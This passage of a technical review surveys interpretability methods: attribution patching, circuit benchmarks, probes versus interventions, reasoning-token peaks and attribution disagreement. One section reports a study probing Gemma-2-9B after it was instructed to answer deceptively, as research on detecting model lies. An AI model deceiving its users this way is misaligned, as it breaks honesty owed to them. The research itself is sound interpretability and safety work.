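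The score is a cruder guide across many components. In a test on Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the actual relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which components to check than for deciding that a component needs no check. On the names task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

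### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real interventions to find out how the gradient estimates are wrong. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns in the errors. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Across many prompts of the same kind, the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same way.

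For a single prompt, Guided-AP works through one MLP layer at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, a layer has 14,336 neurons, and the method makes 256 real measurements:

1. It sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and measures a few from each group.
2. It takes the median error of this small sample and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount.
3. It spends the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates and replaces those estimates with the measured effects.

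The sample has to include ordinary neurons, because the average error nearly doubled on two of three tasks when the researchers took the median error of only the neurons with the largest estimates. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task, probably because a few very large errors can distort a mean.

The natural alternative is to use the same computing time to measure more of the effects estimated to be largest. Compared with this approach, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. It also had lower errors than the versions of integrated gradients and the second-order correction that Zhang and colleagues tested on Gemma.

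These gains matter less for finding important neurons. Both Guided-AP and the alternative found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects on Gemma. Guided-AP shifts the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. A neuron with a large effect but a saturated gradient would still look unimportant unless it was in the small sample.

When there are many prompts of one kind, Guided-AP can use some of them to estimate the average error in each component's gradient estimate, then correct the component's estimated average effect on the rest. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages for attention heads by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any measurements on the new prompts. The researchers project that, where the correction helps, it saves more computation than the initial measurements use after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

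The correction doesn't always help. On the names task, it raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because the researchers measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts may not be typical of its errors elsewhere. An auditor can't tell from the corrected averages alone whether the correction reduced or increased the error, so some of the new prompts still need real measurements.

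### Two robot-control models

Attribution patching can also fail almost completely. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared its estimates with measured effects in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction by using synonyms, using more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements and measured how much this changed the model's error relative to a demonstrated movement.

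| Correlation between estimated and measured effects | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.946 | 0.089 |
| Spearman | 0.972 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but close to useless in π0.5, where neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

Reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Someone who relied on the estimates would wrongly conclude that these layers barely respond when "left" becomes "right". Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25, still not statistically significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation.

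Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers between an early patch and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers past a threshold or into saturation. The models also take in language differently, as GR00T N1.7 uses separate attention layers for it, while the movement generator in π0.5 shares attention with the language model. But they differ in other ways too, so the researchers treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis. Rounding may also have contributed, because some estimates were tiny and each model ran at the numerical precision of its public release.

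Two models are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but the results show that attribution patching can work in one model and fail in another, even when both perform the same task and are tested the same way. Before relying on attribution patching in a new model, researchers should run activation patching on a sample of its components, including some with low estimates.

### One component or a whole circuit

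The comparisons so far have tested gradient estimates against the effect of patching one component while leaving the others unchanged. Researchers often want to find a circuit instead, which is a small set of components that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. Accurate estimates of each component's separate effect do not guarantee a good circuit.

In the example of two bird-detecting neurons whose sum is capped at 1, each neuron has a measured effect of zero on its own, so a perfect estimate would also be zero. A researcher who built a circuit from the components with the largest individual effects would leave out both neurons, and the circuit would fail.

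Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2, as usually described, has 32,491 edges. A popular variant, EAP-IG, adds integrated gradients, moving the activations together from one prompt to the other and averaging the gradients along that path. If the two bird neurons go from 1 to 0 together, their uncapped sum falls from 2 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each neuron's score is −½. The two scores add up to the joint effect of −1, but neither equals the effect of changing that neuron alone, which is zero.

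EAP-IG also requires much less computation than integrating separately for each head. With ten steps, it needs ten backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of components. Integrating separately for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B needs 10,240. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. The table of errors therefore has no integrated-gradients results for the largest models.

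The second-order correction can also confuse the effect of patching one head with that head's share of a joint effect. Zhang and Wang describe calculating the correction for all heads at once to save time in large models. But when every head changes together, $H\delta$ also contains the interactions between heads. Suppose $M = ab$ and both activations go from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone has an effect of −1, which the first-order estimate gets right. The combined calculation adds ½ to each estimate, giving −½, which is each activation's equal share of the joint effect of −1 rather than the effect of patching it alone.

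### Results on the circuit benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests rankings by the circuits they produce. It keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components or edges as they are and gives all the others their values from a contrasting prompt. If $L_k$ is the average margin by which the model then prefers the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0}.$$

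Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit is empty and 1 when it contains the whole model. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from a nearly empty circuit to the full model.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns its ranking of components from interventions on many of them at once. It starts with equal scores for all components. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep and mixes contrasting activations into the others. It then adjusts the scores so that the model is more likely to keep its original answer. As of September 2026, it led the official ranking of methods with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

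Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first update is a form of gradient times input, and that on average this update is a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates use gradients from a model with many components already patched, so they can account for backup components and interactions that a gradient at the original prompt misses.

A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 indicates a circuit that prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because it leaves out components that suppress that answer. CPR therefore rewards finding the components that promote an answer, even if the resulting circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

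Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark also gives too much weight to large circuits. It tests circuits with as little as 0.1% of the components, but it weights them by size, so half of the score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise to 1 by the time the circuit includes everything. They propose a score called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and measures how often the circuit still ranks the right answer higher. On compactness, their method's lead over integrated gradients mostly disappears, with their method ahead for some kinds of components and slightly behind for others.

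Their method and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in largely the same way but differed on the MLP blocks. Patching one component at a time gave a ranking close to that of their method, so the measured effects of single components can still be a good guide to circuits, at least for components this large.

MIB has a second score, CMD, which measures how far faithfulness departs from 1, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang used both scores to test whether better estimates produce better circuits. In five of six combinations of model and task, their five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores. The sixth was the names task in Gemma-2-2B:

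| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| EAP-IG | 3.29 | 0.0541 |
| Five corrected steps | 2.15 | 0.0544 |

For the same model and task, the five-step correction had cut the error on the top five heads from 16.5% to 6.6%. But EAP-IG produced the best circuits by one score, and uncorrected EAP did by the other. Better estimates of single effects usually improved the circuits in these tests, but not reliably.

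According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies worked particularly well in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. One was combining several rankings, and the other was filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, merged the edge scores from different methods, for example by averaging them, and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower but more precise search. Changing the backward pass can also help. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, which replaces ordinary gradients with other rules for passing credit backwards, worked well for ranking edges in Llama 3.1.

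All of these methods need contrasting prompts, and the circuit they find can change with the choice of contrast. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads and MLP matrices without contrasting prompts. It collects gradients for many paraphrases of the same prompts, finds the directions those gradients share, and scores each head or matrix by its contribution to those directions. The paper tests the ranking by corrupting the highest-ranked parts and recording how quickly the output changes. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the ranking did about as well as the EAP methods or better, although both models are small by current standards.

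## Information that can be decoded compared with information the model uses

Patching shows which parts of a network affect an answer, but not what information those parts carry. To find out whether a model's activations contain information about a property, such as an applicant's gender or the truth of a statement, researchers usually train a probe. Here, a model "uses" a property if changing the activations that carry it changes the output.

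### What a probe's score guarantees

Most studies report a probe's accuracy rather than its log loss, but accuracy also puts a floor under the mutual information between a property and the activations. Let the property $T$ take $K$ values, and let the probe's guess $\hat T$ be wrong with probability $p$. Someone who has seen the guess still has to learn whether it is wrong, which takes at most $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. If it is wrong, they also have to learn which of the other $K-1$ values is right, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. This limit on the remaining uncertainty is Fano's inequality. The probe computes its guess from the activations $R$, and computation cannot add information, so

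$$I(T;R)\;\ge\; I(T;\hat T)\;\ge\; H(T) - H_b(p) - p\log_2(K-1).$$

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two steps to the answers of reasoning models. If a property has ten equally common values, a probe with 90% accuracy guarantees $3.32 - 0.47 - 0.32 \approx 2.5$ bits of information about the property, out of a possible 3.3.

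This derivation doesn't involve the rest of the network. Suppose a layer stores two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and the next layer computes the output from $b$ alone. A probe can predict $a$ perfectly, yet changing $a$ never changes the output. The probe's score would be the same if the next layer used $a$ instead. A better probe wouldn't help distinguish these two networks, because they differ only in the later layers.

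In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on sentence-comparison tasks that did not require a particular grammatical property, such as verb tense, and found that probes could often predict the property anyway. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and then tests the model's behaviour again. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Decodability is Not Causality* that this work found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. Later researchers added that the removal has to be both complete and selective, because a property the model uses can look unused if traces of it remain, and an unused property can look used if the removal damages other information.

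### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into pieces and processes each as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the classifier uses it to produce the answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors on the training or test images. They trained probes to predict the total count from a single token, and patched tokens between images with different counts.

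| Token and test | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object token, probe accuracy | low | rising | above 90% |
| Object token, patching changes the answer | yes | yes | no |
| CLS token, probe accuracy | low | above 90% | high |
| CLS token, patching changes the answer | no | no | yes |

The object tokens in the final layers hold information that the model doesn't use. Fano's inequality implies that each of them carries at least 2.5 bits about the count, but replacing them doesn't change the answer. This is partly due to the architecture, because once the tokens have exchanged information for the last time, an object token can no longer affect the answer, much like the disconnected photographs in the DiFull test.

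The middle layers show the opposite mismatch. Huang and Chang used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with only A. The image patch containing A looks the same in both. But when they replaced A's activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run, the model's count changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse replacement changed it from 2 to 1. A's token therefore carried information about the rest of the image, although a probe could not accurately predict the count from it.

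A token could score low on this test and still hold useful information about the count. The probe had to pick the exact count out of ten possibilities, and it learned from only 750 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each activation. The patching results suggest that the token held a rough count. In a test with three objects, patching the rectangle's token into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A probe trained only to distinguish one object from several might have scored well.

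In the middle layers, the count could be decoded from the CLS token, but patching that token had no effect. Redundancy may explain this, because the object tokens still hold the old count at that stage and later layers may write it back into the CLS token. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest a similar explanation. Patching the CLS and object tokens together would test it. All of these results come from one network and 20 pairs of images.

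### Directions in vision-language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether models trained on images and text use visual representations even when the question is only text. They found the direction in each model's activations that separates text from images and subtracted every activation's component along it. They then compared how this affected spatial tasks, such as working out whether a list of steps leads back to the start, with how it affected logic tasks.

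In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction worked best at layer 5, where accuracy fell by 27.6 points on the navigation task and rose by 5.6 on the logic task. A probe scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, but this is weak evidence that decoding and use diverge, because the probe only had to tell navigation prompts from logic prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute its score to vocabulary, such as "left" and "True". A second probe, which could use only the removed direction, also scored 1.000 at layer 5, so the information could be decoded there and also mattered to performance. However, that score was only about one standard deviation above those of probes on random directions.

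The drop in navigation accuracy, from 42% to about 14% on yes-or-no questions, is hard to interpret. A model that had lost only its spatial information and guessed would be right about half the time. Scores this low suggest that many answers were in the wrong format, so the removal may have damaged more than spatial reasoning.

Two other models in the study give a better comparison, though neither is clean:

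- BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images. In the understanding route, a probe on a single direction reached 0.729 at layer 27, well above random directions, but removing that direction had no significant selective effect. Removing 16 directions did do damage, but it cost the control tasks 32 points and the spatial tasks only 20. The removal was not selective, so it can't settle whether the model uses the spatial information there.
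- In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 76 points and left a logic task intact. A probe on that direction told navigation prompts from logic prompts only 54% of the time, against 82.5% for an average random direction. But the removal barely affected navigation in this model, so the probe was again measuring something different from what the intervention changed.

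To rule out vocabulary as an explanation, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the path ended ahead of or behind its starting point. In the model Emu3, the probe was right 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it.

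Another possibility is that the probe computed the answer itself. The best probe for this property in Emu3 worked at the embedding layer, before the model could have done much reasoning. When the instructions are only steps forward and back, the answer is a simple sum, which a linear probe can learn to do. The probe's score would then show that the prompt's numbers are available, not that the model has worked out where the path ends. Emu3's very low accuracy on yes-or-no questions also suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

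### The features behind a truth probe

In their truth-probe study, Tiwari and colleagues start with a direction that does affect behaviour. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". A probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. To see what the probe was detecting, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

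They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by the size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-16 lists shared only two features. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
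| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing only the 16 features most aligned with that direction had about a third of that effect, even though it changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the features that ranked high on both lists. A list of the probe's most heavily weighted features would therefore describe the probe better than it would explain the model's answers.

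Much of the problem is that alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature can point exactly in the probe's direction but almost never activate. The set in the first row was chosen with activation taken into account, and it flipped nearly three times as many answers as the most aligned set. The gradient ranking has the same weakness as alignment, because Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient alone instead of multiplying it by the activation.

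In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. So the features push the model towards saying "True", and removing them did not make it more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary of features.

### Emotion in speech models

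*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) avoids several of these problems because its probe and its intervention concern the same property at the same point in the computation. Five speech models classified the emotion in recordings from two collections as happy, sad, angry or neutral. On average the models were right 47.4% of the time, while a linear probe on the activation that produced the answer was right 75.2% of the time, even for speakers it had not been trained on. The probe's accuracy implies that the activation carries at least about 0.8 bits of information about the emotion, out of a possible 2.

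Peng and Nuchged split this gap of 27.8 points in two. They trained another classifier that saw only the model's scores for the four options, and compared it with both the model's answers and the full probe:

- About 10 points of the gap came from the model choosing badly among its own scores, for instance because it favoured one option regardless of the recording. Correcting for such favouritism, without using any labels, improved the answers in all ten combinations of model and collection, by 1 to 14 points.
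- The other 18 points came from information that the activation held but the option scores did not reflect. In Phi-4-MM on one collection, the model was right 28% of the time, the classifier on its scores 35%, and the probe 72%.

One experiment tested whether decodable information outside the directions that feed the option scores affected the answers. It used pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and replaced four directions of one recording's activation at an intermediate layer with values from the other. Replacing the directions that feed the option scores changed the answers more often than replacing random directions, by 2 to 36 percentage points. For the most decodable directions outside that set, the difference was at most 2.1 points, and significantly more answers switched to the other recording's emotion in only one of the ten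 combinations.

In that one combination, the effect was strongest when Peng and Nuchged made the replacement at layer 20. The replacement moved the option scores towards the other emotion, but rarely far enough to change which option scored highest. Whether the model "uses" this information therefore depends on whether one measures the scores or the answer, as with the pattern block in BlockMNIST.

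The result is good evidence that those four directions have little influence. It is weaker evidence that the emotion information as a whole has little influence, because some of that information may lie in the directions left in place.

### Readable early in training, but rarely steerable

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured decodability and influence during the training of six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 at every model size from the first checkpoint on. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.91.

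Xun then tried steering, adding the probe's direction to the activations to push the model toward a chosen answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect than adding random directions. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped significantly in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would be significant by chance.

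The paper's subtitle says that representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but in most cases steering never became effective, so the data are weak evidence about the order. The method also had trouble detecting small effects in large models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, so the only positive result was below the noise floor in both the 6.9-billion-parameter model (0.029) and the 12-billion-parameter model (0.033).

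A model can use a direction even if steering along it has little effect. Zhang and colleagues found that removing one direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy by 76 points, while adding to it or amplifying it at the same layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They suggest that the model already uses the signal as fully as it can, so more of it makes no difference. Xun did not test removal.

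The near-perfect probe scores are also less impressive than they look. The largest model could barely do the tasks at step 1,000, so the property was probably easy to predict from the prompt itself. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from training, but the earliest checkpoint in the study was at step 1,000.

### Information peaks in reasoning models

In one well-known case, a measure of information and an intervention seemed to agree. Qian and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to six reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They estimated the mutual information between the last-layer activation at each step of the working and the activation for the correct answer. At no more than 5% of steps, the estimate jumped far above its usual range. Most of these peaks corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

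Banning some of these words, by setting their probability to zero, substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, while banning the same number of other words had little effect. This suggests that the peaks mark words that matter to the reasoning, but not that the model uses the information measured there.

#### What banning a word changes

Banning "Wait" doesn't remove the information, because the model computes the activation before choosing a word, and the peak has already occurred when the ban takes effect. The last layer's activation can influence later steps only through the chosen word, and "Wait" carries almost no information about whether the answer is 12 or 15. Any harm from the ban must therefore come mainly from the different text that follows. When Qian and colleagues banned "Wait", a model might get around the ban by writing "But wait", and accuracy sometimes recovered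 as they banned more words.

The comparison with other words may be unfair too. If the control words came from the whole vocabulary, most would rarely appear in a mathematical solution anyway, so banning them would change little. Words that appear in solutions as often as the tested words would make a better control.

A second experiment by Qian and colleagues acts more directly on the activations. Whenever a model produced one of the peak words, they passed that word's activation through a middle or late layer a second time. This improved accuracy on three benchmarks, including a relative gain of 20% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME 2024 competition problems. That set has only 30 problems, so the gain was five problems at most. They compared the method with the unmodified model but not with repeating a layer at other words, which might also have helped.

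#### What the peaks measure

The estimate differs considerably from mutual information. Qian and colleagues used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence whose value is not in bits and changes with a setting called the bandwidth. They also plotted the peaks for individual problems. Each problem has one fixed correct answer, so there is no uncertainty about the answer for an activation to reduce, and the plotted number can only reflect how the two activations resemble each other.

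Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) reused the method in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* and found that a badly chosen bandwidth destroys the signal. Even after adjusting the bandwidth, they found no peaks on logic problems in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it had peaks on 63% of mathematics problems and 80% of coding problems. A Llama model had peaks on at least 87% of each kind of problem. The Qwen model could write at most 512 tokens of reasoning and the Llama model 4,096, which may explain some of the difference.

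The theory behind the peaks assumes that the model makes the best possible guess from its activations. Under that assumption, Qian and colleagues prove that the probability of error is at most half the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so more information should mean fewer errors. A model that ignores information in its activations can do much worse, as the speech models did.

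#### Later tests

Later studies of banned words mostly point the other way. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and similar words, together with their spelling variants, which also blocks "But wait". They tested QwQ-32B, one of the models in which Qian and colleagues had found peaks:

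| Benchmark | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |

Results for two other text models were similar. The ban did more harm on some image questions, where one model lost 7 points. Wang and colleagues looked at individual solutions and found that the models still checked their work, but less often and without explicitly introducing the checks.

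*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar list of words in a small model from the DeepSeek family that Qian and colleagues studied. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems barely changed at any level of difficulty, and the solutions were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

The word lists may explain part of the conflict. Qian and colleagues' peak words include "So", "Let", "Therefore" and "Since", which neither later study banned. Mathematical writing needs such words, so banning them could hurt performance regardless of how much information the activations hold. A direct test would be to ban the reflective words and the logical connectives separately in the same models.

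"Wait" also has more than one role. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each occurrence by whether it comes before or after the jump in the probability the model gives its answer. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought. After it, the model has usually found the answer and is checking it. An activation in the second group could be highly informative about the answer simply because the model has already worked it out, and banning the word there would have little effect on the answer.

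In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations instead of the word. They found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait", and changing many of these features altered the reasoning that followed, for example by making the model start again or double-check. This is better evidence that the model uses the information in its activations just before "wait". However, they chose the features for their effect on that word, so the experiment does not show that information about the correct answer caused these changes.

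### What high and low scores permit

A high probe score on new data is evidence that, for similar inputs, the activations contain at least as much information about the property as the bound gives. But the probe may have computed the property from simpler information, so the score doesn't show that the network computed it. Training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations helps to distinguish these cases. A high score is enough if the only aim is to detect the property, but it doesn't measure how much the output would change if that information were removed.

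We can infer less from a low probe score. As in the counting model, the probe may have been trained on too few examples or to answer too precise a question. Even if a layer contains no information about $T$, the model may still rely on $T$. For example, if the layer stores only the exclusive-or of $T$ and an independent fair bit, every probe for $T$ performs at chance, yet flipping $T$ flips the stored bit and any output that depends on it.

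If a layer holds no information about gender and every route to the output passes through it, the output cannot be correlated with gender across the population. But no probe can establish that a layer holds no such information, because a probe's score is only a lower bound on the information present.

To show that a model uses a property, and not only that a probe can predict it, researchers have to change that property. After removing it, they should train a new probe to check that it is gone, and test the model on unrelated tasks to check that little else was removed. Matched pairs like Peng and Nuchged's recordings make this easier because the two activations differ mainly in the property under test.

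## Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Changing a property inside a network and retesting the network takes work, so many people who examine models instead run several attribution methods and trust whatever the methods agree on. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had run into methods that disagreed. Auditors who compare methods usually want to know whether the model relies on a feature.

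All but one of the data scientists thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and at the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that both methods list.
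- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient over a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

How much two methods agree depends heavily on the measure of agreement. Suppose one method's top three features are, in order, income (positive), debt (negative) and age (positive), and another's are debt (negative), income (positive) and age (negative). Feature agreement is 100%, sign agreement is 67%, rank agreement is 33% and signed rank agreement is zero.

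Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods. Four use gradients: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), run the model on altered inputs. The four datasets covered criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs.

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
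|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS), neural network | all 15 pairs | negative for some defendants in 14 pairs |
| News articles | LIME with the others | 0.27 on average |
| News articles | KernelSHAP with the others | 0.11 on average |
| Photographs, scored by segment | LIME with KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The two photograph results come from the same network, so no single number describes how well "the methods" agree.

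In a second study, 25 participants (12 of them from the interviews) saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. They often based their choice on the method's theory or publication date (33%) or on which explanation matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two used a measure of fidelity to the model.

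Intuition is a poor basis for judging explanations in an audit because it favours unsurprising ones. Some research also relies on it. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three methods partly by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, but a method can meet that criterion without describing the model correctly.

### What a disagreement means

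Sarpong and Commey think that most reported disagreements reveal little about the model. In their view, a disagreement is informative only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. They propose four steps for investigating one:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
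2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier checks leave it unexplained.

In the lending model, for example, the conditional Shapley value of neighbourhood was 0.9 and the interventional one was 0. An auditor would find the cause at the second step.

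The protocol is sensible, but the principle behind it is too strict. Two methods that share every choice compute the same quantity, so any gap between them is approximation error. Varying one choice at a time is more useful in an audit. Once approximation error is ruled out, a gap between integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values with the same baseline shows that features interact. A gap between conditional and interventional Shapley values shows that features depend on one another in the data.

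### Agreement compared with steering

Most auditors who find that their methods agree do no further checks. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also compared the shared ranking with interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for its layer-7 activations. They trained two probes on these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network that received only 116 of the features was right 74% of the time.

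They then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, averaging each method's scores over 2,000 sentences. The three methods give identical scores for the linear probe, so only the neural probe can be used to compare them. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input.

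To measure the features' effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one feature at a time by an amount scaled to its usual activation. They recorded how far this moved GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured effects of the 116 features.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
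| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural | integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural | gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural | size of probe's weights | −0.01 | – |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The attribution methods agreed with one another much better than they predicted the size of the effects, and did not predict their direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention.

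The estimates are rough. With 116 features, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.44. When the researchers steered every token instead of only the last one, the neural probe's correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three methods, and none was significant. They also drew 20 features at random ten times. None of the 150 resulting tests was significant after correction, but with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even in a single test. For the linear probe, the average correlation with effect size across the ten draws was still 0.26.

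#### Explaining the probe, steering the language model

A larger problem is that the attributions explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately, because they wanted to know which features matter to GPT-2. But a low correlation between the two could then mean either that the attributions misdescribe the probe or that the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features.

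The first explanation cannot hold for the linear probe, because each score is exactly the feature's contribution to the probe's output, relative to the baseline. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from the known difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. A cleaner test would attribute GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" to the features and compare those scores with the effects of the same interventions. Such scores are attribution patching estimates, which are accurate in some models and fail in others.

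#### A baseline that cancels the average

The failure on direction has a likely cause in the arithmetic. For the linear probe, the average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar x_j - b_j),$$

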